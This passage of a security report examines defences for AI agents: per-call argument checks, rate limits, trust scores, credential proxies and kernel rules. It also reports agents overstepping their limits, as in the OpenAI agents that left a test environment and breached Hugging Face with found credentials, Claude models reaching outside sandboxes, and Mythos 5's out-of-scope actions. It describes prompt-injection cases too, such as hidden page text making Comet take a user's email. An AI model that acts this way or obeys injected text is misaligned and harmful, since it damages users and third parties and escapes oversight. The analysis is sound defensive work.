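Mellafe Zuvic connected real LangChain tools to a fake merchant system and supplied a call that a hijacked model might write to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Dantuluri and Sundi similarly ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model.

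Leaving out the model was reasonable because both studies examined what happens after a model goes wrong, but it means the tests can't show how often models go wrong. The tests also cover only default settings. A LangChain developer can add an approval step or a policy check, and neither study counted how many do. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the three frameworks that failed every test claims to be an authorization system.

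Each study also promotes a fix that its own authors built. But the two studies independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph and name the exact versions examined, so anyone can check the central finding. *Delegation Without Trust* also reports that a "default runtime" failed against all four threats. That result is much weaker evidence, because Dantuluri and Sundi wrote the runtime themselves and left out every protection they were testing for.

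### ScopeGate's check on each call

Mellafe Zuvic's fix is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools. It applies these rules to every call:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must be on an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that needs protection against repetition must come with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a duplicate request.
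5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

If the firm's approved list contained only Marlow Print's account, 4471, ScopeGate would refuse the payment to account 9902. It would refuse whether the model had followed a planted instruction or somebody had tampered with the model during training.

The policy must come from people or ordinary software, never directly or indirectly from a model, and it can't change during a conversation. Otherwise, text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the list of approved suppliers. The firm therefore has to add new suppliers to that list before the assistant can pay them.

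ScopeGate refused all 48 forbidden calls in a prepared set, which included misspelled tool names and account numbers with invisible characters. The set had exposed a bug in an earlier version, where a rule that refused only amounts above a ceiling let through NaN ("not a number"), the value software uses for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN exceeds a ceiling comes out false, so the rule did not refuse it.

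In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker and received the reason for each refusal before its next try. It made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 rounds, and all of them failed. Two cheap models handling a simulated payment job each attempted the attacker's payout in 10 out of 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. In a separate check, it allowed all 10 harmless calls. These tests are small and use one author's scenarios. However, ScopeGate decides by a simple lookup, so its refusals should be more reliable than a model's good behavior.

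ScopeGate can determine whether a call is permitted, but not whether it serves the user. If the approved list contained every supplier, the assistant could pay the wrong one. It could also pay the right one repeatedly, because the ceiling applies to each call and ScopeGate keeps no running total. The idempotency rule helps only if a repeated payment carries the same key and the payment service rejects duplicates, because ScopeGate itself checks only that there is a key.

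### How much a rate limit allows

The most that agents can do under a rate limit is

L = k × r × T × v

where k is the number of agents with their own limit, r is how many calls each may make per hour, T is how many hours pass before someone stops them, and v is the most that one call can do.

An hourly rate limit doesn't stop an attacker from slowly copying a whole customer list. An agent limited to 50 customer records an hour can read 36,000 in 30 days if it runs around the clock, and no single hour will look unusual. If it splits the job among ten sub-agents that each have their own 50-record limit, the total is 360,000.

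Lowering the rate limit doesn't help much, since it has to be high enough for the busiest hour of legitimate use. And no rate limit that allows payments can stop a single wrong one, such as the assistant paying the stranger with one call at an ordinary time of day.

Rate limits slow down an agent stuck in a loop, or a hijacked one that tries to copy an entire mailbox in a few minutes, and give people time to notice. The total loss depends on both the rate limit, r, and the time to detection, T. At a limit of 50 customer records an hour, one agent can take 400 records if someone detects the theft after eight hours, and 36,000 if nobody looks for 30 days.

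The simplest remedy for the sub-agent problem is to make the whole group share one limit. Rules that only narrow permissions don't necessarily do this. AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, issues a token for each approved call, and an agent that delegates a token can't give the recipient a larger call budget than its own. That rule alone would let a supervisor with a budget of five calls give five to each of ten workers, for a total of 50. To enforce a shared limit, the gateway would also have to subtract every worker's calls from the supervisor's budget.

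### Limits on total effect

A spending ceiling limits the harm directly rather than the number of calls, which makes a large difference even for a small firm. The table shows how much a hijacked assistant could send the stranger in one day under several limits, assuming the firm had enough money and nobody intervened.

| Limit | Most the stranger could receive |
|---|---|
| 20 payments an hour, of any size | Everything in the firm's account |
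| 20 payments an hour, up to $2,400 each | $1,152,000 |
| $2,400 in total for each of ten sub-agents | $24,000 |
| $2,400 in total for the whole task | $2,400 |

The last row is the best of these, but it still includes the full loss from the March invoice. A ceiling limits the damage but doesn't check who gets the money, so the firm would still need a rule about the receiving account.

A single-use token limits total spending only if the issuer also limits how many tokens it will issue for a task. AgentCap's sample payment token works only once, but the agent can ask for another. None of AgentCap's seven conditions for issuing a token depends on how many payments the agent has already made.

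Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with a simpler system that used only expiry times and call budgets. In their scenario, the simpler system let eight calls through before the budget ran out, whereas AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The scenario is small and was written by AgentCap's designers, but it illustrates that an attacker can also use a call budget large enough for the task.

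Limits on total effect suit money because dollars are easy to count, but data is harder to measure. A service that counts requests might return thousands of records for a single request, and one email can contain the whole customer list. Counting records is better, but one leaked password may do more harm than a thousand leaked mailing addresses. For sensitive data, a rule about where the agent may send it is probably more useful than a rule about how much it may send.

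### AgentCap's trust score

AgentCap also tries to learn from an agent's behavior. It keeps a trust score t for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and can range from 0 to 1. A normal outcome raises the score slightly:

t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

An anomalous outcome reduces it by 30%:

t′ = 0.7t

An outcome is anomalous if AgentCap refuses a request or if the surrounding software flags a call that went through. Three anomalies in a row lower an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After two, the agent can no longer take actions that change anything, such as sending money. After three, its score is below 0.3, and AgentCap revokes all its permissions and confines it to a sandbox. The sample payment permission requires a score of at least 0.8, so even one anomaly blocks new payments until the score recovers.

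Recovery is slow. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so after n normal outcomes

1 − tₙ = 0.99ⁿ(1 − t₀)

Setting tₙ to 0.8 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.2 / (1 − t₀)) / ln(0.99)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Anomalies in a row | Score | Normal outcomes needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 79 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.274 | 129, if someone first releases the agent from the sandbox |

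This penalizes honest agents that set off false alarms. If AgentCap wrongly flagged one harmless call in every 50, the assistant's score would eventually fluctuate between about 0.48 and 0.68. It would never return to 0.8, so the assistant couldn't make any payments.

Yet the same settings let a patient attacker's score recover between attempts. With 79 normal outcomes between attempts, each attempt starts from a score of at least 0.8. An attacker who only wants to keep the agent out of the sandbox needs 21 normal outcomes between attempts. Faster recovery would help honest agents and attackers equally. Closing 5% of the gap after each normal outcome, for example, would reduce the 79 outcomes to 16.

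Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with 23 combinations of settings. It sandboxed the misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies and approved the one legitimate request in every trial. The results show that administrators can make the score more or less strict. They provide little evidence about false alarms over weeks of work, or about an attacker who spaces out attempts.

A bigger weakness is that the score changes only in response to what other checks detect. If the payment to 9902 passed them all, AgentCap would count it as a normal outcome and raise the assistant's score from 0.8 to 0.802. The score is also tied to one agent's identity. If every new sub-agent starts at 0.8, an attacker who can create sub-agents can use a new one instead of waiting for an old score to recover.

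### Websites that try to identify agents

A public website has to recognize agents from the requests it receives. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains why this is hard with an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. If the agent shares the user's cookies and passwords, it clicks the same buttons as the user, from the same logged-in account.

Browsers send a line of text, called the User-Agent string, that is supposed to identify them. But any program can send any string, and browsers have long copied each other's strings because some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize. Chrome's string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari." Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, sends the same string as Chrome.

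Signed requests would identify operators more reliably. Under Web Bot Auth, a set of proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the operator of an automated program signs its web requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A website can use the public key to verify which operator sent a request, and could admit operators it knows while slowing or refusing others. However, an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign.

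A signature also can't show what the agent has been reading. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a Comet user asked for a summary of a Reddit page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to take email from the user's Gmail and give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account. Valid signatures on all of Comet's requests would not have prevented this. An attacker could also hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon, where the agent would read them while shopping.

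Amazon has tried to make agents identify themselves, first with technology and then in court. It alleged in its complaint that it put up a barrier against Perplexity's Comet on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). That October, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate its agent transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*).

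On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which covers people who access a computer without authorization. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). But the court decided that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). For the same reason, it found Amazon's claim under a similar California law unlikely to succeed.

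The judges did not rule on whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's post whether this leaves users themselves exposed to lawsuits.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta.

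Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. The identification Amazon demands would show who is calling, and the storage Meta describes is meant to prevent theft, but neither would establish that Muse buys what its user wanted.

Websites may also want to block agents for commercial reasons. Educated Guesswork notes that Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, which an agent could ignore. A website that can recognize agents can exclude those that hurt its business. As long as websites can do this, some agents will have a good reason not to identify themselves.

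### The case for identity and limits

Defenders of identity checks say that other checks don't work without them, though few claim that identity checks reveal an agent's purpose. *Delegation Without Trust* argues that even if a policy engine makes the right decision, it will authorize the wrong party when the credential is forged or stolen. Designs that compare a call with the user's request have the same weakness. If the stranger could pose as the manager, the request would name account 9902, and every later check would confirm that the payment matched the request.

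Identity also makes it possible to work out what happened, which is why NIST objects to shared credentials. AgentCap logs each decision as it is made and puts the log record's identifier in the signed token, so the firm could trace a payment to the decision that allowed it.

Once the firm knows which agent paid, it can revoke that agent's access and leave the others running. Revocation reduces T in the formula above, and a rate limit reduces r. Together they can keep the damage small, but only if somebody notices a problem. In the invoice example, the first sign might be a reminder from Marlow Print several weeks later that the firm still owes it $2,400.

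When a firm can't undo an agent's action, checking the arguments before the call is much more useful than recording the call afterward. If an assistant books the wrong meeting room, a good log and a quick correction are enough. But the firm may be unable to recover a bank transfer, and it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential contract to a stranger.

### Evidence that would settle the question

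The two framework audits show that argument checks are often missing, but not how much harm this causes. Incident reports could help if they recorded whether the caller was genuine, whether the credential was stolen, whether the policy permitted the call, and whether the agent stayed within its limits. Companies should spend first on identity checks if most losses involved stolen or shared credentials, but better checks of this kind would have prevented few losses if most came from genuine agents making permitted calls at a normal rate.

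Researchers could measure this more directly by giving the same live agents the same work under identity checks and rate limits alone, then adding a check on call arguments, like ScopeGate's, and then a check on sources. The attackers would need to know the defenses and have weeks to work slowly, because a short test would make rate limits look more effective than they are. The useful results would be the money lost, the records leaked, the time until someone noticed the attack, and the number of legitimate calls refused.

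For public websites, the most useful study would compare rates of fraud and disputed orders across signed agents, unsigned agents and people shopping for themselves. Amazon and other large retailers can best collect those figures, at least for the agents they can recognize.

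## When other credentials are within an agent's reach

Revoking a token, capping its budget or tying it to one payment affects only the requests that use that token. Suppose the firm gives its assistant a permission to pay $2,400 into Marlow Print's account, 4471, and nothing else. Suppose also that a bookkeeper wrote a script for the monthly payments and left the payment service's API key in a configuration file on the assistant's computer. If the assistant can run shell commands, it can read that file and use the key to pay the stranger's account, 9902. The key is valid and has no restrictions, so the payment service sends the money.

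NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain more access. A firm may therefore gain less from narrowing the agent's own permissions.

### Permission and reach

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish what a program may do directly (its permissions) from everything it can cause to happen, including through other programs. This larger category is an agent's reach, and it includes whatever the agent can do with the keys it finds.

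One credential may open a store that contains others, so reach can grow in steps. If R₀ is what an agent can do at the start of a task, then

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ everything permitted by credentials the agent can obtain using Rₙ

The agent's full reach is the set we have when this growth stops. In the bookkeeper example, R₀ contains one payment and the ability to read files on the computer, and R₁ contains the whole payment service.

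Narrowing the agent's permissions shrinks R₀. This helps a lot if the agent can no longer reach the places that contain keys, but very little if it can still read one powerful key. An assistant that can only search the mail can't open the bookkeeper's file, but it may still find passwords that people have emailed each other. In the broker experiment, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, but that figure includes only the actions its token covered, not any that other credentials within its reach would have allowed.

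An agent can misuse a stray key only if it can read the key and send it to a service that accepts it, so a firm can prevent this misuse by blocking either step.

### Closing the ways around a narrow permission

A narrow permission is effective only if every action passes an enforcement point, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation in 1975. Many agent systems check only tool calls, but one permitted call can start a program that does many other things. In an example from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a script containing a `git commit` command, which saves changes to a project, and runs the script later. A check on tool calls would not detect the commit. ScopeGate and Progent have the same limitation if one of the agent's tools can run arbitrary code.

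The agent also must not be able to open its own network connections. If all its traffic goes through a gateway, it can use a stray key only if the gateway forwards a request containing it. The gateway can also hold the agent's legitimate secrets, so they never reach the model.

Anthropic documents a proxy of this kind for Claude. The sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent works, contains no credentials and sends every outbound request to the proxy. The proxy then does one of three things:

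- If the request matches a credential rule, the proxy attaches the credential and sends the request on.
- If the request matches only a list of approved hosts, the proxy sends it without a credential.
- If the request matches neither, the proxy blocks it.

An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, one path prefix or read-only requests. For the March invoice, the proxy might attach the payment key only to requests for the payment service's `/payments` path. But the account number is in the body of the request, so the proxy would also attach the key to a request to pay account 9902. The firm would still need to check the request's arguments, or have the proxy attach a token that only allows payments to one account.

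A secret-holding proxy reliably prevents one kind of loss, because the agent can't leak a secret that never enters its sandbox, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. But the firm then has one program that holds all the secrets, and it must protect that program better than it protects any agent.

An agent restricted to approved destinations can still leak data if it uses an attacker's credentials there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its designs. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* describes one of these failures. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained an attacker's API key and led Claude to use that key to upload files to Anthropic's own file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the service was on the approved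 list, and the files landed in the attacker's account.

This is Hardy's problem again. The proxy checked where the request was going, but the attacker supplied the key, which determined whose account received the files. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own token. The same rule would stop the firm's assistant from using the bookkeeper's key.

### Agents on a user's own computer

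Many people run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which NIST describes as convenient and risky. Such an agent can usually open everything its user can, often including cloud keys, saved tokens and the browser's stored cookies. In another incident that wal.sh describes, Claude read cloud credentials from their usual file on a user's machine and sent them out. An agent with access to the user's files can do this even if nobody has granted it access to the cloud.

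An agent that operates a logged-in browser doesn't have to look for credentials, because the browser sends the right cookie to whichever site the agent visits. The browser works like a secret-holding proxy without any rules. A firm can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites it needs. A separate user account on the computer can also limit which files the agent can reach.

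NIST tells companies to manage credentials across the whole organization, because an agent may find keys that have nothing to do with its task. It also suggests running local agents inside hardened software or a tightly controlled container, which limits the files and programs they can reach. It notes that many people expect cloud deployments to isolate agents better, but it expects local agents to persist.

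### Limits in the operating system

Operating systems can also restrict a program more tightly than its user's account does. Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues introduced in 2010 for FreeBSD, brought capabilities to ordinary Unix programs. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters "capability mode." From then on, it can't open a file by its full path or connect to a new network address. It can use only the file descriptors it already holds or receives from other programs, and each descriptor can carry limits such as read-only access. A program can't leave capability mode, and every program it starts inherits the restriction.

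A script that an agent wrote under Capsicum would therefore have no more access than the agent. But a descriptor can cover a whole directory. If the firm gave its assistant a project directory that contained the bookkeeper's configuration file, the assistant could still read the key. Capsicum also works best when programmers know what a program will need, and an agent's needs are hard to predict. Landlock, a later Linux feature, similarly lets a program restrict itself.

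ActPlane builds on this principle of self-restriction and adds rules about sequences of events. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and labels processes and files according to what has influenced them. A process that reads `.env`, a file where developers often keep keys, receives a label. The label spreads to programs the process starts and files it writes. A rule can then block any labeled process from connecting to an outside address. The agent may add rules, but it can't weaken the ones in place before it started.

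Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from real software projects. They prepared 190 sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule through a direct tool call, a script or a command hidden inside another file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three systems that check tool calls, including a version of FIDES, detected 34% to 40% of them, and almost none of the hidden ones.

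The gap between the systems is more informative than the 77.2%, because a check on tool calls can't detect what happens inside a script, however good its rules are. ActPlane missed more than a fifth of the violations, largely because a language model had written some of the rules too narrowly. Detection rose to 94.7% after the researchers showed the model each missed case and let it revise the rule once, but those cases wouldn't be known before a real attack. Many of the rules concerned work habits, such as running tests before saving changes, so neither percentage measures how well ActPlane protects keys.

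When ActPlane blocked an action and explained which rule it had broken, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of detected cases, compared with 31.4% after a generic refusal. A firm that blocks an agent without telling it why may therefore have to block it repeatedly.

ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%. It doesn't inspect the contents of files, and it offers no protection if an attacker compromises the kernel. If a rule names a particular program, an agent can evade it by writing a substitute, although ActPlane would still detect the substitute's network connections.

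### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their test environment and, between July 11 and 13, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment was supposed to let the agents use the network only to install software packages, so they started with a narrow permission and got the credentials they used against Hugging Face elsewhere.

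OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several kinds.

| Credential | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|
| 14 user tokens from a public dataset | Write access to Hugging Face through those users' accounts |
| Cloud credentials | Several of Hugging Face's public cloud environments |
| A credential for a tool that manages server clusters | A list of about 54 connected systems, and administrator-level access to a cluster |
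| VPN credentials | Hugging Face's private network, and a way past the network protections around its code |
| A code repository key | Source code, including the ability to change a private repository |
| Token-signing material | New tokens, one of which the agents used to download a private file from a user's account |
| Messaging credentials | The company's internal messaging platform |

The 14 user tokens were already public, so anyone could have used them. OpenAI also found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They only read data in two of those accounts.

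Some of Hugging Face's credentials were far broader than any one job required. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a summary of the company's technical timeline, reports that one stored object contained 136 keys and that one credential had administrator rights across several clusters. After the initial break-in, nearly every step used valid credentials or permissions already granted. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. These measures could have limited what the agents did after the break-in, though they would not have fixed the software flaws that let the agents in.

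Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its own evidence on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

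Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one credential for an internal package service, and in June agents obtained administrator credentials for that service. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. Later that month, agents in a separate test found signing material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator tokens. A company that revokes old tokens also has to replace the signing key, because anyone who has the key can create new ones.

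The agents' test environment had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI concludes that this wasn't enough, because the agents could reach shared services that had connections of their own. It is now restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations and barring high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. Two separate layers of controls enforce these limits, so one failure shouldn't open a route out.

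The intrusion shows that an agent's own narrow permissions may not contain it, and it gives companies a strong reason to narrow all their other credentials. Hugging Face had no control over the permissions OpenAI gave its agents, but it could limit what a stolen cluster credential could do.

### How often models use what they find

Anthropic has measured how often its models take such opportunities. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Claude models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and something outside each sandbox would help the model finish the task.

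Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. Some of these cases may not have involved a stray credential, because an agent that gets out of a sandbox may instead reach the public internet or data it wasn't meant to see.

Even a fifth would be a very high rate for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day, but Anthropic designed these scenarios to tempt the models, so ordinary work should produce fewer cases. The newest models may also do better. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

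Anthropic tried simple measures at deployment: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they ran, and giving the model a way to report security holes. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The size of the effect suggests that models often reach outside because nobody has told them where the boundary is.

### Misled agents and overreaching agents

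An agent may use a stray credential because an attacker misled it, as in the file-upload incident, or because the credential would help it finish its task. The Siren scenarios and the Hugging Face intrusion were overreach, since no outside attacker directed the agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another case of overreach. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. The nine runs are counted whether or not those actions involved credentials.

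Designs that track where data came from may not stop an agent from using a credential it finds on its own. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to use the bookkeeper's key, FIDES can treat the call as untrusted and refuse it. But if the manager asks the assistant to check why a payment failed, the assistant might find the key in the firm's own files. The firm may have labeled those files as trusted, so a source check might allow a call that uses the key. Comparing the call with the manager's request would work better, because the manager never authorized that credential. IntentCap goes further by letting only a tool's definition determine which credentials the tool uses, so the assistant couldn't supply a key it found in a file.

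Capability designs handle an agent's own overreach and manipulation by attackers in the same way, provided the agent can't get around the enforcement point. A proxy can reject unfamiliar keys regardless of why the agent tried to use them. Clear instructions and better training are more useful against overreach than against attackers, who can keep rewording their text.

Whether zero-trust checks at the service stop an agent from using another credential depends on the kind of credential. A bearer key will work for the agent unless the policy engine detects that the request comes from an unusual machine. A sender-constrained token fails if the agent copied it without its private key. But on a user's own computer, the agent may be able to use the private key too, and the request will come from the usual machine.

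### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports describe agents that caused trouble, so they can't show how often agents with narrow permissions and no stray keys nearby do their work without harm. Nobody files a report when an agent finds a key and ignores it, or when a proxy blocks a request.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives one of the few published counts that include uneventful runs. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

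Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful accident rate, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training, and many of those runs may have had no internet access. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The count also depends on which transcripts are searched. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents because it missed a set of runs with internet access.

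Test conditions can also make agents look more dangerous than they are in normal use. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%.

A company could estimate the rate of misuse by its own agents by logging every task, including the harmless ones. If it found no misuse in 30,000 independent tasks, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. That assumes it would have noticed any misuse, which is doubtful if the agents were using valid keys under their users' own accounts.

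## Can a permission express what the user meant?

Suppose the firm has removed every stray key from the assistant's computer and gives the assistant new permissions for each task. Someone still has to decide what those permissions should cover when the manager asks the assistant to pay Marlow Print's March invoice. The manager wants the right amount paid once, to the right supplier's own account, but the request mentions only a supplier and a month. Software can't compare a payment directly with what the manager wants, so each design compares it with a substitute.

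### Four stand-ins for intent

DelegateGuard uses a purpose label, such as `contract.summarize`. A trusted program writes the label into the grant, and the agent attaches its own label to each action it proposes. The monitor only compares the two as text, so a hijacked agent can label any action `contract.summarize/format`, even one that sends the contract to a stranger. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried attacks that abused the labels, which gained nothing, but only because the grant also limited the data and the sinks.

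AgentCap has the model declare its purpose by choosing from a list that a developer has approved for each tool. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't trust this choice, since a hijacked model can pick any purpose on the list. A model can also truthfully declare that it is paying a bill while it pays the wrong company.

IntentCap relies on the files, destinations and approvals that the user explicitly selected in their own message. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter these, which makes them the hardest of the four stand-ins to forge. But they contain only what the user thought to specify. A user who selects a whole folder to get one report summarized has authorized the agent to read everything in it, while mentioning only a supplier doesn't authorize any account.

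*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduced Conseca, a Google prototype that, like Progent, has a language model write a policy from the request. The model sees the request and context that a developer has decided to trust, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses, but no email bodies. It writes rules for each tool and a reason for each, which people can review. Ordinary code then enforces the rules.

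The main risk is that the model guesses wrong. In one example, a user asked the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model wrote a rule that replies must come from the user, go to a company address and have "urgent" in the subject line. That rule would block a reply headed "Re: Server down" but allow a reply to any colleague, on any matter, as long as the agent put "urgent" in the subject. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent and found that it often blocked legitimate calls because it restricted arguments to values the model had anticipated.

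Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email from an employee that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. An agent with no policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is a good result because permission depended on the user's request. But under that request, the policy could not distinguish which emails the user would want the agent to obey.

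Surapani and colleagues point out that if the model that acts also writes its own permissions, a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself more. Conseca avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the policy model. Progent does the same for its first policy but lets the model read tool results when it proposes updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in those results could lead the model to relax the rules. Progent's solver detects any update that expands permissions, so whether the expansion takes effect depends on whether someone approves it.

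Shi and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the system approved every expansion automatically. Attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. A model can therefore write a fairly good policy when the request states a clear goal, as many of AgentDojo's do. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed.

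### Leaks through a permitted sink

An action can match a permission in every field and still reveal a secret, as the code-review comments did in DelegateGuard's tests. Tran-Truong and colleagues explain why with their Proposition 1. It concerns any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores the content and volume of the data. If an active grant permits a sink that outsiders can see, then some sequence of actions sends arbitrary secret content through that sink with the monitor's permission. The proof is short:

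1. Take a harmless action that the grant permits, with holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L and visible sink s.
2. Replace the harmless text with the secret, and keep h, p, o, L and s the same.
3. The monitor ignores the text, so it must make the same decision and permit the action.
4. Anyone who can read s can now read the secret.

The second step requires the secret to have the same labels as the harmless text. In DelegateGuard this is easy, because the agent declares the labels itself. Labels that the agent couldn't change would help with secrets from unrelated files, but not in code review, where the grant allowed the agent to put embargoed vulnerability data in a comment.

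*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on checks that vet material, such as a tool description or a web page, before an agent uses it. A safe version and a leaking version may present the same evidence, in which case a sound check must treat them alike.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the boundary with 26 attacks. Some requested a data destination or authority outside the grant, which a correct monitor refuses by definition. Others stayed within the grant but stretched the purpose label, declared secret data unlabeled, passed secrets to another agent through shared memory, or hid them in a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers compared five treatments and also ran five legitimate tasks under each.

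| Treatment | Attacks that leaked, out of 26 | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules about which labeled data may go where | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor that searches for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better here than a plain list of allowed sinks. Both missed the same three leaks, all in code review. DelegateGuard did better on a separate set of ten unauthorized actions, refusing all ten while the list permitted them all. In five of these, an agent acted after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an allowed sink.

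The output monitor stopped every leak because it inspected the content, but it couldn't distinguish a leak from a legitimate disclosure. It blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because their output was supposed to contain the protected material. Its perfect score against attacks also overstates its protection, because the test secret contained a marker planted for the monitor to find. A real secret has no marker, and an agent could paraphrase it.

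In a test with three other workflows that publish something, 36 of 84 attacks leaked past DelegateGuard. When the researchers treated every legitimate sink as internal, none leaked. They recommend combining capabilities with a content check on public sinks and an explicit, trusted decision about what may be published, but they haven't built that combination yet.

### Field ownership and public issues

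IntentCap might seem exempt from the proposition because, unlike DelegateGuard, it checks where each field's value came from. In IntentCap's example with two PDFs and a GitHub issue, only the user can choose the repository, but text from the PDFs may go into the body of the issue.

Suppose the repository is public and one of the PDFs contains a confidential price list next to the table the user wanted. The table and the price list would come from the same source and fill the same body field, which IntentCap allows. It would therefore make the same decision about both, and the proof would work as before. This is an inference from the two designs, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test the case.

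Field ownership still limits the leak, because the secret can go only to the repository the user chose, and an attacker must be able to read that repository to get it. A system could also track confidentiality, as FIDES does, and refuse to publish anything from a confidential PDF. But that would also block the table the user asked for, unless someone labeled the parts of the PDF separately or approved the text of the issue.

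### Mistakes in the grant

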